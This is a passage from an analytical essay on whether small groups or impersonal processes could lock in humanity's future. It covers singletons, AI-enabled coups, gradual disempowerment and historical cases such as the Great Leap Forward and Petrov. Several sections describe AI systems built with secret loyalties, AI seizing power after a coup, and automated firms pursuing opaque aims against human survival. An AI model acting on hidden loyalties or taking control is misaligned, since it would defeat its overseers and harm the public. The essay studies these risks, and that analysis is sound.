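Some people take seriously the idea that a few actors could seize control and keep it forever, even though no dictatorship has lasted that long. They think past dictatorships fell for particular reasons that new technology, above all advanced AI, could remove.

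### A world with no outside

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. A world government would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

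Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and he sees advantages in a good one, such as an end to arms races. But he worries that a bad one would have no other society outside it. When a country is ruinously governed today, its rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this can happen in a bad singleton. In the earlier example of the hundred villages, families from healthy valleys resettled the three that had died out. If one village ruled all hundred, its mistakes would leave no healthy valleys from which to resettle the others.

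Bostrom says a singleton might also be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop challengers from emerging. He does not explain in any detail how that would work.

### How totalitarian regimes have ended

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined the obstacles to seizing and keeping control. He writes that totalitarian governments try to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and he thinks only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to retain power. A regime that wanted only obedience could presumably use much less.

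Most of these regimes were short-lived. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four, and in that time they murdered about a quarter of the population, according to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*. The Soviet Union lasted much longer, but it killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. In extracts from his chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan says the deep question is whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If it was by accident, future dictators could learn from them.

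Caplan thinks the main difficulty is succession. When a dictator dies, nobody can be sure that the next one will share his convictions. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers who are willing to take risks. Once the regime is stable, it attracts opportunists who are more cautious and squeamish, and after two generations they vastly outnumber the believers.

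Foreign countries make the problem worse. A totalitarian state with freer rivals must let its most capable people learn from those rivals, or it will fall dangerously behind. These people are also the most likely to become its next leaders, and learning about life abroad weakens their faith in the regime. If the state isolates them, it protects the succession but grows weaker. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rival to fall behind and its people would have no other society to compare it with.

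| What ended or softened regimes | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | China after Mao | Longer lives, or an AI that carries on the leader's aims |
| Outside rivals | Nazi Germany in 1945 | World government, or an overwhelming military lead |
| Loss of belief at the top | The Soviet Union in the 1980s | No freer countries to learn from |
| Resistance from below | East Germany in 1989 | Surveillance and automated police |

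Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, roughly estimated the risk over the next century at below 1 percent, partly because it assumed that a dictator who had the means and made the attempt would have only a 5 percent chance of success. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a constant risk of half a percent per century adds up to about 5 percent over ten centuries. Both are guesses, as Caplan and 80,000 Hours acknowledge.

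Even a thousand years of tyranny may not be a trap by Kosoy's definition, which depends on the share of long-term value lost. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, and recovered completely afterwards, it would lose 0.1 percent of that value. To be a trap, the regime must last far longer than anything Caplan estimates, or do harm that continues after it ends.

### Storing a goal for a million years

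The most detailed case for extreme permanence is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. They claim that it would make it technically possible to preserve a complicated set of goals without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Whether anybody would want to do this is a separate question. The argument goes roughly like this:

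1. *Record the goals.* A written constitution preserves its founders' words, but later judges have to guess what they meant. If the founders were digital minds, officials could store them whole and consult a copy whenever a new case came up.
2. *Protect the record.* Computers keep many copies in different places, compare them regularly and repair any that have changed.
3. *Carry out the goals.* AI officials, police and soldiers do the work. They don't grow old, and the institution can copy the ones it trusts, so it never faces a succession.
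4. *Prevent drift.* The institution tests these workers against the stored originals and resets any that have begun to differ.
5. *Keep out challengers.* It has enough power to stop any rival from becoming dangerous.

The second step is the easiest. Suppose the record is a billion bits long and each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted each day. Computers check the copies daily and reset each bit to the value that most copies hold. With three copies, about a million bits will go wrong over a million years. With seven, the chance that even one does is about 1 in 80,000.

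This assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't help against someone who changes all seven on the same night. Finnveden and his co-authors accept this kind of limit, saying that worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action could still interrupt the institution. The main difficulty is therefore whether the institution can prevent deliberate change, including by its own officials.

That depends partly on how an artificial mind stores its goals. Copying would protect goals kept in something like a separate file, but further learning could alter goals that are mixed up with everything else the mind has learned. The institution could reset its officials every year, but they would then forget what they had learned that year. It could also forbid any reasoning that might change its values, though that would stop progress in philosophy. The ban would probably slow technology too, because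 new technologies raise philosophical questions, such as whether a digital copy of a person has that person's rights.

A singleton could do this because it has no rivals, but an ordinary state's neighbours would overtake it. The fifth step therefore supports the fourth. An institution that tried to freeze its goals before dealing with its rivals would be in the same position as Caplan's isolated dictatorship.

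### Ruling without helpers

Storing a goal does not give anyone power. Taking power has always required the cooperation of a great many people, which is one reason Kosoy's first clause has been true in politics.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and any of them may refuse.

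Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of obeying. All ten obey only about 3 percent of the time. If obedient machines replace eight of the commanders, the plotters' chance rises to 49 percent, and if machines replace all ten, nobody is left to refuse. Real commanders watch one another and tend to obey or refuse together, so 3 percent is too low, but replacing them still removes the possibility that they refuse.

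Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in 2025. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which summarises their report for the research organisation of that name, concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk. They identify three dangers:

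- *Open loyalty to one person.* A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey him and nobody else.
- *Secret loyalty.* Somebody who helps to build a system could make it serve him covertly. An army might then adopt the system without knowing whose orders it would follow in a crisis.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people could have the strongest systems to themselves for a time, and so command better planning and more skilled labour than everyone opposed to them.

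The report recommends most of the remedies that these dangers suggest. To restore parties that can say no, AI systems should refuse to help with coups, independent experts should search for hidden loyalties, and several institutions should have access to the most powerful systems.

The argument assumes that the AI obeys the plotters. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for AI systems with other aims to seize power. That risk is a good reason for plotters to hesitate, but if they went ahead, everyone else might still end up locked in, under the AI systems instead of the plotters.

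*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) considers what changed with Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. The essay predicts that competitors will soon have similar abilities, and eventually so will anyone who downloads an open model. That would weaken the third danger, since nobody would keep exclusive access for long. But the essay also predicts that a smaller coalition could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a well-chosen moment. Both effects could be real. A small group could seize power more easily but would find it harder to keep, because the next group would have the same tools. Permanent control therefore seems to require a lead that others cannot copy.

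### Decisions that outlast a regime

The philosopher William MacAskill puts less weight on coups. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he responds to sceptics who doubt that people today can improve the very long-term future except by preventing extinction. *Path-dependence* means that where things end up depends on what happened along the way.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists mechanisms that could fix the future's course and describes them as fairly likely to appear within our lifetimes. They include a global concentration of power, institutions enforced by AGI, and the first immortal beings. Opinions have often changed because old people died and younger ones thought differently, and that process would stop if the same people stayed in charge. People might also gain the ability to modify themselves, and someone certain of a creed could make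 himself unable to doubt it. Whoever designs new kinds of beings can choose what those beings value. The first settlers of other star systems might hold those systems for as long as the stars last. Some of these changes could fix the future gradually, without anyone seizing control.

They also make a short-lived dictatorship more dangerous. Suppose a regime lasts only fifty years, but in that time settles the nearby stars with beings designed to share its outlook. Its fall on Earth would come too late to stop that outlook from spreading, so a regime need not be permanent to trap a civilisation.

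MacAskill is not very confident that such events will occur. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. That would leave most of the uncertainty in place. If the future had even odds of being very good or worthless, the fall would be like learning that the odds were really about 79 to 21. In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader calls his arguments "surprisingly robust" but suspects that many of the proposed interventions may have no effect.

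### How long states have lasted

There is little historical evidence that a few people could keep control permanently. Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 ancient empires and found that they lasted about 220 years on average, with roughly the same risk of ending at any age. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used a larger collection that included Luke Kemp's Mortality of States dataset. They found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The studies disagree about whether the risk rises in the early years, but neither found that states become safer as they age.

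If empires faced a constant yearly risk of collapse and lasted 220 years on average, about 1 percent would last a thousand years and practically none would last ten thousand. A regime would need to cut that yearly risk by a factor of about 6,500 to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

Modern dictatorships have been even shorter-lived. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1999) found that military regimes since the Second World War had lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. This fits Caplan's account, since a party has some way of arranging the succession.

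These figures count the ends of particular states and regimes, but the people under them did not always escape autocratic rule. Pharaohs ruled Egypt for most of three thousand years, through some thirty dynasties. More than half of the autocracies that broke down between 1946 and 2010 gave way to another autocracy. People could in principle stay trapped under a succession of short-lived tyrannies.

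The record also contains no singletons, since every state in it had neighbours or mortal rulers, and nearly all had both. The figures therefore reflect the strength of the old causes of collapse and should not be used to estimate how long a regime without them would last. Defenders of the lock-in view have to explain what would make a regime last 6,500 times longer, but the data do not rule it out.

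### The conquest of the Inca state

In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in what is now Peru, and killed thousands of his attendants in an afternoon. Atahualpa's army was camped nearby, and he ruled perhaps ten million people. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats this as evidence that a small group with a modest technological advantage can take over a large region.

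Steel, horses and surprise explain Atahualpa's capture fairly well, but not the conquest of the empire. An epidemic, often thought to have been smallpox, had reached the Andes some years before Pizarro. It probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which left two other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, to fight over the throne. Atahualpa had only just won when the Spanish arrived, and many of Huáscar's supporters were glad to see him captured.

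Peoples whom the Incas had conquered also joined the Spanish. The Huanca supplied them with food, porters and soldiers, and their lords later gave the Spanish courts accounts of this aid. When Manco Inca besieged Cusco in 1536 with tens of thousands of men, fewer than two hundred Spaniards and a much larger number of native allies held out.

The 168 men seized the top of an existing hierarchy after disease and civil war had split it, and thousands of local people fought beside them for reasons of their own. It is therefore misleading to say that 168 men conquered ten million people. It is hard to see how they could have succeeded against a united state.

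The case is still stronger evidence against Kosoy's first clause than this suggests. Divided societies are common, and the Huanca, who wanted to be rid of the Incas, helped bring about nearly three centuries of Spanish rule without having to agree to it. A small group may need many helpers without needing any of them to understand what they are helping to do.

The conquest is evidence against the view that a few can keep control, because the men who carried it out kept very little of what they had won. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the Spanish Crown later took firm control of the colony, which it held until its army lost the battle of Ayacucho in 1824. Still, the Inca state never came back, so the conquest was terminal for that society in Bostrom's sense of the word.

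### Whether concentrated power is brittle

Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that domination tends to undermine itself. He uses "Goliath" for a society built on hierarchies in which some people dominate others and control their labour. As the elite takes more, the rich compete more fiercely for the top positions, corruption spreads, and the poor become less healthy and less willing to defend the system. A narrow ruling group also makes worse decisions. The society then collapses under a drought, epidemic or invasion that a more equal one might have survived.

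The Inca state fits this pattern in some respects, because the Spanish paralysed its government by capturing one man. The Mapuche, in what is now Chile, had no supreme ruler to capture, and most of their territory stayed outside Spanish control until Spain's empire in South America ended.

It is less clear that the curse would still apply with the technologies in the lock-in argument. Several of its causes depend on how people behave, such as hungry soldiers deserting or ambitious generals plotting, and an AI workforce built to obey would do neither. Bad decisions, environmental damage and quarrels among the few people at the top would remain possible.

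If a global tyranny proved brittle, its fall might leave nobody in a position to rebuild. Kemp thinks many ordinary people lived better after earlier collapses, because they could go back to farming without supporting an empire. He expects a collapse today to be far worse, because societies are now connected worldwide, depend on complex supply chains and possess nuclear weapons.

Another objection, made in *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, is that the ruling elite would itself evolve over thousands of generations and its values would shift. Dynasties would fail much sooner, because children only partly resemble their parents. If a founder is three standard deviations more ruthless than average, and the correlation between parent and child is 0.4, his child will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above average and his grandchild about 0.5. But a thousand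 human generations take about 25,000 years, and a regime with advanced biology could select or alter its heirs much faster. The essay also makes an exception for artificial rulers that are immune to evolution, which is the case that Finnveden and his co-authors describe.

### Closing every exit

Defenders of this view have to show that a regime could remove every threat to its survival, because any one that remains can end it. Suppose that succession, outside rivals and revolt each contribute a third of the yearly risk in Arbesman's figures. Removing two of them raises the chance of lasting a thousand years from 1 percent to about 22 percent, but the chance of lasting ten thousand is still only about 1 in 4 million.

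The critics have to show much less. If one way out remains, with a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding each year, the regime has a 99 percent chance of falling within 50,000 years. But the critics still have to show that the way out stays open while the regime tries to close it, and that the people who get out can recover what was lost. The fact that every past regime has fallen does not establish either.

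However, treating the exits as separate probably makes lock-in look harder than it is. Reliably obedient AI could close several of them at once. It would provide a successor whose goals never change, police who never refuse orders, and perhaps the military lead needed to remove outside rivals. The case for lock-in depends heavily on AI staying obedient, and nobody has shown that it can do so for a decade, let alone a million years.

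The same dependence could be the regime's weak point. When the Soviet plotters lost one unit, they did not automatically lose the rest. If every soldier and official is a copy of the same system, anyone who finds a way to subvert one may be able to subvert them all. The regime could use several different designs to guard against this, but it would then have to make sure that they never disagreed.

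## The view that no one needs to steer

Some researchers think a civilisation can enter a trap while everyone in it is only trying to earn a living, win an election or keep up with a rival. They therefore think it is a mistake to concentrate on people such as coup plotters or the makers of engineered viruses.

If they are right, the first clause of Kosoy's hypothesis could be true and still be little reassurance, because the problem would be with the second clause. Large numbers of people do try the same unusual thing at once when they gain from it and their competitors are already doing it.

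### Only one Earth

Suppose ten villages fish in the same lake. If one of them catches an extra 10 tonnes this year, the fish breed less well and future catches fall by 30 tonnes in total. That village bears only a tenth of the loss, so it gains 7 tonnes overall, while the ten villages together are 20 tonnes worse off. If each village had its own lake, the one that overfished would bear the whole loss. Its careful neighbours would do better, and in time other villages would copy them.

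Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, argue that humanity learned to manage its surroundings largely through competition between groups. Groups with useful customs, laws and techniques, such as irrigation systems, grow and spread. They then exploit a larger area, which gives them new problems to solve and new resources for solving them. Human groups have grown roughly a hundred-million-fold in this way. The argument that the process now works against humanity starts from four observations:

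1. In the very long run, human evolution works mainly through competition between groups with different cultures.
2. Looking after a whole planet requires laws and technical systems that cover the whole planet.
3. People usually learn to manage a resource only once they have formed a society on the same scale. Strong fines for pollution, for example, are more common within countries than between them.
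4. Groups that compete in a shared environment become better at extracting resources from it.

The old process could produce good management of a planet only if there were many planet-sized societies and the restrained ones outlasted the others. But there is only one Earth, and its 200 or so countries share it like villages around a single lake. Robin Hanson has a closely related worry, that cultures drift into harmful habits when too few distinct ones remain. Companies may be a bigger problem than countries, because competition can change their habits much faster. There are an estimated 300 million companies, they last less than 20 years on average, and most have no territory to look after.

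Waring and colleagues allow for several exceptions. Communities sometimes agree on rules for sharing a resource, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented, and countries sometimes sign treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on CFCs. The models behind the argument also leave out foresight, so people may solve shared problems more easily than the models predict. Waring and colleagues recommend using competition to encourage cooperation, for instance through carbon tariffs. They therefore argue that global restraint goes against the pattern of human history, but not that it is impossible.

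The theory is also new and untested, as its three proponents acknowledge. They think present ways of living will be in danger fairly soon but extinction is very far off. A collapse that people recovered from would not be a trap by Kosoy's definition.

### Fourteen candidates

Seabirds eat floating plastic because they cannot tell it from food. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, asked whether industrial societies might be making a similar mistake, and drew up a list of fourteen "Anthropocene traps". (The Anthropocene is the period in which human activity has come to dominate the Earth.)

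The researchers compiled their list of traps at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. In a questionnaire, 28 members of staff suggested 61 processes that shape the modern world. After seminars on evolution, ten of the researchers proposed traps, and the final list was settled in two half-day workshops. To qualify, a process had to begin as something useful, show signs of harming human well-being worldwide or be predicted to do so, and include a mechanism that makes it harder to escape later.

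| Group | Traps | What makes escape hard |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Oversimplified production, growth for its own sake, ecological overshoot, international division, contagion | Lack of alternatives, conflict, environmental tipping points |
| Technology | Locked-in infrastructure, chemical pollution, existential weapons, autonomous technology, misinformation | Mostly the difficulty of uninventing things |
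| Structural | Short-termism, overconsumption, disconnection from nature, loss of local social ties | The harm falls far away or much later |

The traps develop in four phases: somebody starts a practice, it spreads worldwide, its early harms stay hidden, and people find it very hard to stop. Antibiotic use went through these phases. Doctors adopted antibiotics because they saved lives, and for a while new drugs made up for bacteria's growing resistance to old ones. Resistant infections have now caused more than a million extra deaths.

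Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues judged that 12 of the 14 traps could be in the final phase, although four of these may only have reached the phase before it. They also rated the 182 possible effects of one trap on another, and found that about 45 percent make the other trap worse and only 3 percent weaken it. If this is right, several fairly mild problems could be serious in combination.

But the method cannot show how likely any of this is. One research centre did most of the work, and the people who proposed the traps also helped to set the criteria and assess the results. They listed only processes with a mechanism that makes escape hard, so the list can't show how common such mechanisms are among global trends in general. The researchers also use "trap" more loosely than Kosoy does. Nuclear weapons could plausibly cost humanity most of its future, but people's disconnection from nature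 probably could not, at least by itself. The researchers call their assessment a first step, and the fourteen are best treated as candidates.

### Whoever takes part

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, introduces processes that tend to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Someone can wander off for a moment and the rest will keep going, and the person at the front may change several times without affecting where they end up. He notes that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

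His main example is a story about what he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt AI software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. People don't object much, because goods are cheap and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. By the time everyone realises that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

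Critch then changes who does what. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up with the companies. Every version ends the same way because competition still rewards faster production.

This makes it hard for one careful company to help. Suppose twenty companies could take the next step towards automation, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of doing so this year. The chance that at least one does is 99.92 percent. If one company promises never to take the step, the chance is still 99.89 percent.

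Competition alone doesn't explain why the companies turn against people. A company whose AI reliably served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast, and its shareholders presumably want breathable air. In the story, the companies' real aims are opaque products of training, so badly designed AI is partly to blame. But well-designed AI would not completely solve the problem. If a thousand companies each used a little of the oxygen, each company's shareholders would suffer only a small part of the harm it caused, just as each village around the lake did.

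Critch thinks people probably need both to give AI systems strong preferences against harming humanity and to reduce the competitive pressure. He makes a similar point about two countries that deter each other with threats of annihilation. More reliable alarms would reduce the chance that a malfunction starts a war, but the underlying danger is that each side relies on such threats. He adds that some processes of this kind are good, such as the routines that keep very reliable organisations safe even as their staff change.

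### When systems stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from companies to culture and the state. A person can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers find it worth their while to grow, ship and brew it, and she can usually pay because somebody finds her own work worth buying. In their view, this mutual need is a large part of what makes society serve people at all. Their argument has six claims:

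1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
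5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. Wealth buys political influence, for instance, which can bring more wealth.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people could lose the power to influence events or even to feed themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

This could happen without a sudden leap in AI or a conspiracy among machines, and it might not look like a disaster at first. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. If their share fell to 3 percent while the economy grew twentyfold, total wages would buy as much as before, but workers would have far less say over what the economy produced. They could also become poorer in practice, because richer buyers could outbid them for land, the supply of which would not grow twentyfold.

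Much of the argument depends on the second claim, which can be tested only roughly against history. Governments that live off oil depend less than most on their citizens' work and taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries more authoritarian. Even if Haber and Menaldo are right, their finding doesn't show what would happen if a state needed nobody, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

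Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich by owning shares or receiving state payments, but they would still count the loss of control as an enormous loss of human potential. If shareholders and voters could still direct the AI systems working for them, losing their jobs would not disempower them. But if AI systems worked on a scale that nobody could oversee, ownership might give people little more than an income.

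*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment could cause unrest or leave companies without customers, and either might halt the process. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies that profit from replacing people would use those profits to influence policy and public opinion. That is a reason to doubt that deliberate resistance would stop the process, but a war or economic collapse could interrupt it without anyone planning to, though people might not use the interruption to regain control.

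### The price of caution

A 2026 essay, *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, goes much further and claims that extinction is the default outcome for any civilisation, with or without AI. Suppose everyone knew that a monster would wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spent an affordable amount on stopping it. The essay predicts that they would almost certainly fail, because leaders who paid for the defence so long before it brought any benefit would lose ground to leaders who didn't.

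The size of this disadvantage depends on what a country gives up for the defence. If the defence lowers its growth from 3 percent a year to 2.5 percent, a rival that started equally rich and kept growing at 3 percent will be about 2.6 times as rich after 200 years. But if people pay for the defence by cutting luxury spending equal to 1 percent of their income, their country need not fall behind. The essay's argument is therefore much stronger for precautions that slow growth or weaken armies than for other precautions.

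Its second argument is that gains and losses multiply. Suppose a society's wealth has an equal chance of rising by 50 percent or falling by 40 percent each decade. The average wealth of many such societies grows by 5 percent a decade, but a civilisation has only one history. One rise and one fall leave it with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it had, so its wealth will typically shrink towards nothing.

The essay's author admits that, taken literally, this would doom every organism and species as well as every civilisation. He concludes only that survival requires some strong corrective mechanism, and he doubts that civilisation has one. A reader commented on the essay that civilisation has several: people can have children and rebuild, adapt, and make decisions both individually and together. The same reader mentioned the worldwide ban on CFCs and noted that groups which prepare for pandemics suffer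 less from them.

In the example, if repair limits each fall to 20 percent, a rise and a fall multiply to 1.2, and the typical society grows instead of shrinking. The author responded that this more hopeful account could easily be correct, but that a few threats without early warning signs would be enough to cause extinction. Both views are probably right about different kinds of damage, since repair can make a shrinking society grow but requires survivors.

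### What is left for small groups

Even if nobody controls the process, a small group may trigger the final disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many small disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Suppose a society suffers one serious shock each decade. If it has a 99 percent chance of recovering from each, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a century. If gradual decline has cut its chance of recovering from each shock to 90 percent, its chance of getting through the century falls to about 35 percent. People would probably blame whoever caused the last shock, even though a healthier society would have survived it.

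A group may also speed the process up. The Production Web begins when researchers publish a new algorithm. If somebody else would have published it two years later, the researchers have brought the process forward by two years, which could matter a great deal if regulators needed that time.

A few governments or companies that profit from a harmful practice can also stop everyone else from ending it. Small groups can help people escape a trap too. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. They had no power to ban anything, but governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later. So even if few people can steer a civilisation, it can matter who discovers a danger and who has a veto.

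### Slow, visible and partly reversible

Many of the processes this view describes take decades, and people can see them happening. Some have already reversed despite competition. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, although that is still enough for a catastrophe. Leaded petrol was once the normal fuel for cars, but Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

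These successes are good evidence against the strongest versions of the view, including the essay's confident prediction that the monster would win. They are weaker evidence about harder cases. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and they could switch to substitutes at a tolerable cost, whereas nearly every industry has depended on fossil fuels. Slow processes also give people more time to become dependent. A step that is easy to undo at first may be expensive to reverse thirty years later, once cities, jobs and pensions rely on it.

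Even so, a society can escape a situation that is difficult to leave. A country that depends on coal can keep its elections, newspapers and engineers, and use them to build something else. Most of the fourteen candidates seem to be escapable in this way, so they are traps in Kosoy's sense only if they lead to something worse, such as a nuclear war. Gradual disempowerment is more dangerous because it would weaken people's ability to change course while giving them reasons to do so. They could reverse it fairly easily at the start, but most of them would still be benefiting from it then.

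## How far small groups can reach, and what survival so far proves

Kosoy said only that for most of human history an individual could hardly do irreparable damage to all of humanity. Whether that still holds depends on how much harm a few people can now do and how well everyone else could recover. Nobody has trapped humanity yet, so the best evidence comes from people who did enormous harm, tried to, or came close.

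### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, under Mao Zedong, set out to turn China from a poor farming country into an industrial power within a few years. Within months, officials merged nearly all rural households, about 120 million, into some 26,000 communes. Villagers planted crops far too close together and melted down their tools to make mostly useless steel. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state collected grain as if the reports were true.

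The famine that followed was probably the deadliest in history. Some estimates put the number of dead as low as 15 million, but the journalist Yang Jisheng put it at 36 million in *Tombstone* (2008), and the historian Frank Dikötter put it at 45 million or more in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). According to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), by the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, the country produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive. Regions that grew more food per person had higher death rates, apparently because the government could not easily adjust its demands when harvests fell short. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued with it.

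A small group in command of a state made about a fifth of humanity try the same unusual thing within a year. This is evidence against both parts of Kosoy's claim, including the second, because she thinks large numbers of people rarely do this at once.

The damage had limits, though. The party's orders applied only within China, so from 1961 the country could buy grain from Canada and Australia. The party also reversed much of the policy, cutting the grain quotas, letting families farm private plots again and sending about 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside. Grain output, which had fallen by more than a quarter between 1958 and 1960, recovered by about 1966.

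If the same leaders had ruled the whole world, there would have been no foreign grain to buy. But by Yang's figure, even a worldwide famine as severe as China's would have killed between 5 and 6 percent of humanity, which is below Bostrom's 15 percent threshold for the devastation of civilisation. One leadership's policy can therefore kill tens of millions of people without coming close to trapping civilisation, as long as somebody can reverse it.

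### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, as Nielsen notes, sought weapons that could kill nearly all humans, whereas Mao did not want a famine. By 1995 the cult had tens of thousands of followers in Japan and Russia, several trained scientists and probably hundreds of millions of dollars.

In 1993 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of their building in Tokyo. Nobody died, because they used a harmless strain that vets give to animals as a vaccine. The cult also built a factory to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne, but never got it working properly. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members hurriedly made a small, impure batch and released it on the Tokyo subway by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. They killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Police arrested most of the leaders within months.

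The cult had the money and the will to do far more damage, and was held back mainly by a lack of skill. That is reassuring only while the skill stays scarce, and Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop today. A single failure is also weak evidence that such groups will keep failing. If each had a one-in-ten chance of success, the first would still have a 90% chance of failing.

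### Two officers

A few people in nuclear-armed states can already cause destruction on a scale that Aum Shinrikyo could not. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Other witnesses remembered the incident differently, and it is unclear how close the captain came to firing.

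In the usual version of the story, firing the torpedo from B-59 required three officers to agree, because Arkhipov happened to be aboard. The other submarines in the group required only two. If each officer had an independent 50 percent chance of agreeing, Arkhipov's presence cut the chance of a launch from 25 to 12.5 percent.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he did not trust the new system and expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for ground radar, which showed nothing, so the common claim that he saved the world is uncertain.

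Neither officer could have destroyed much alone. One torpedo might have sunk a few ships, and the catastrophe would have come from what the two governments did next. The officers' reach depended on rivals who would feel forced to respond, and on weapons built by hundreds of thousands of people, none of whom had to approve an attack on the day.

Because no war followed, these incidents provide no evidence about recovery. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled how soot from burning cities would affect harvests, and estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Some researchers think the estimate assumes too much soot. Even if it is right, a few billion people would survive. *Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live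 in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to either not learn about the threat or not respond to it in time.

A small group has probably been able to harm everyone since about 1960. It may still be true that such a group would struggle to trap everyone permanently, but that now depends on whether the survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, which nobody knows.

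### Novices in a laboratory

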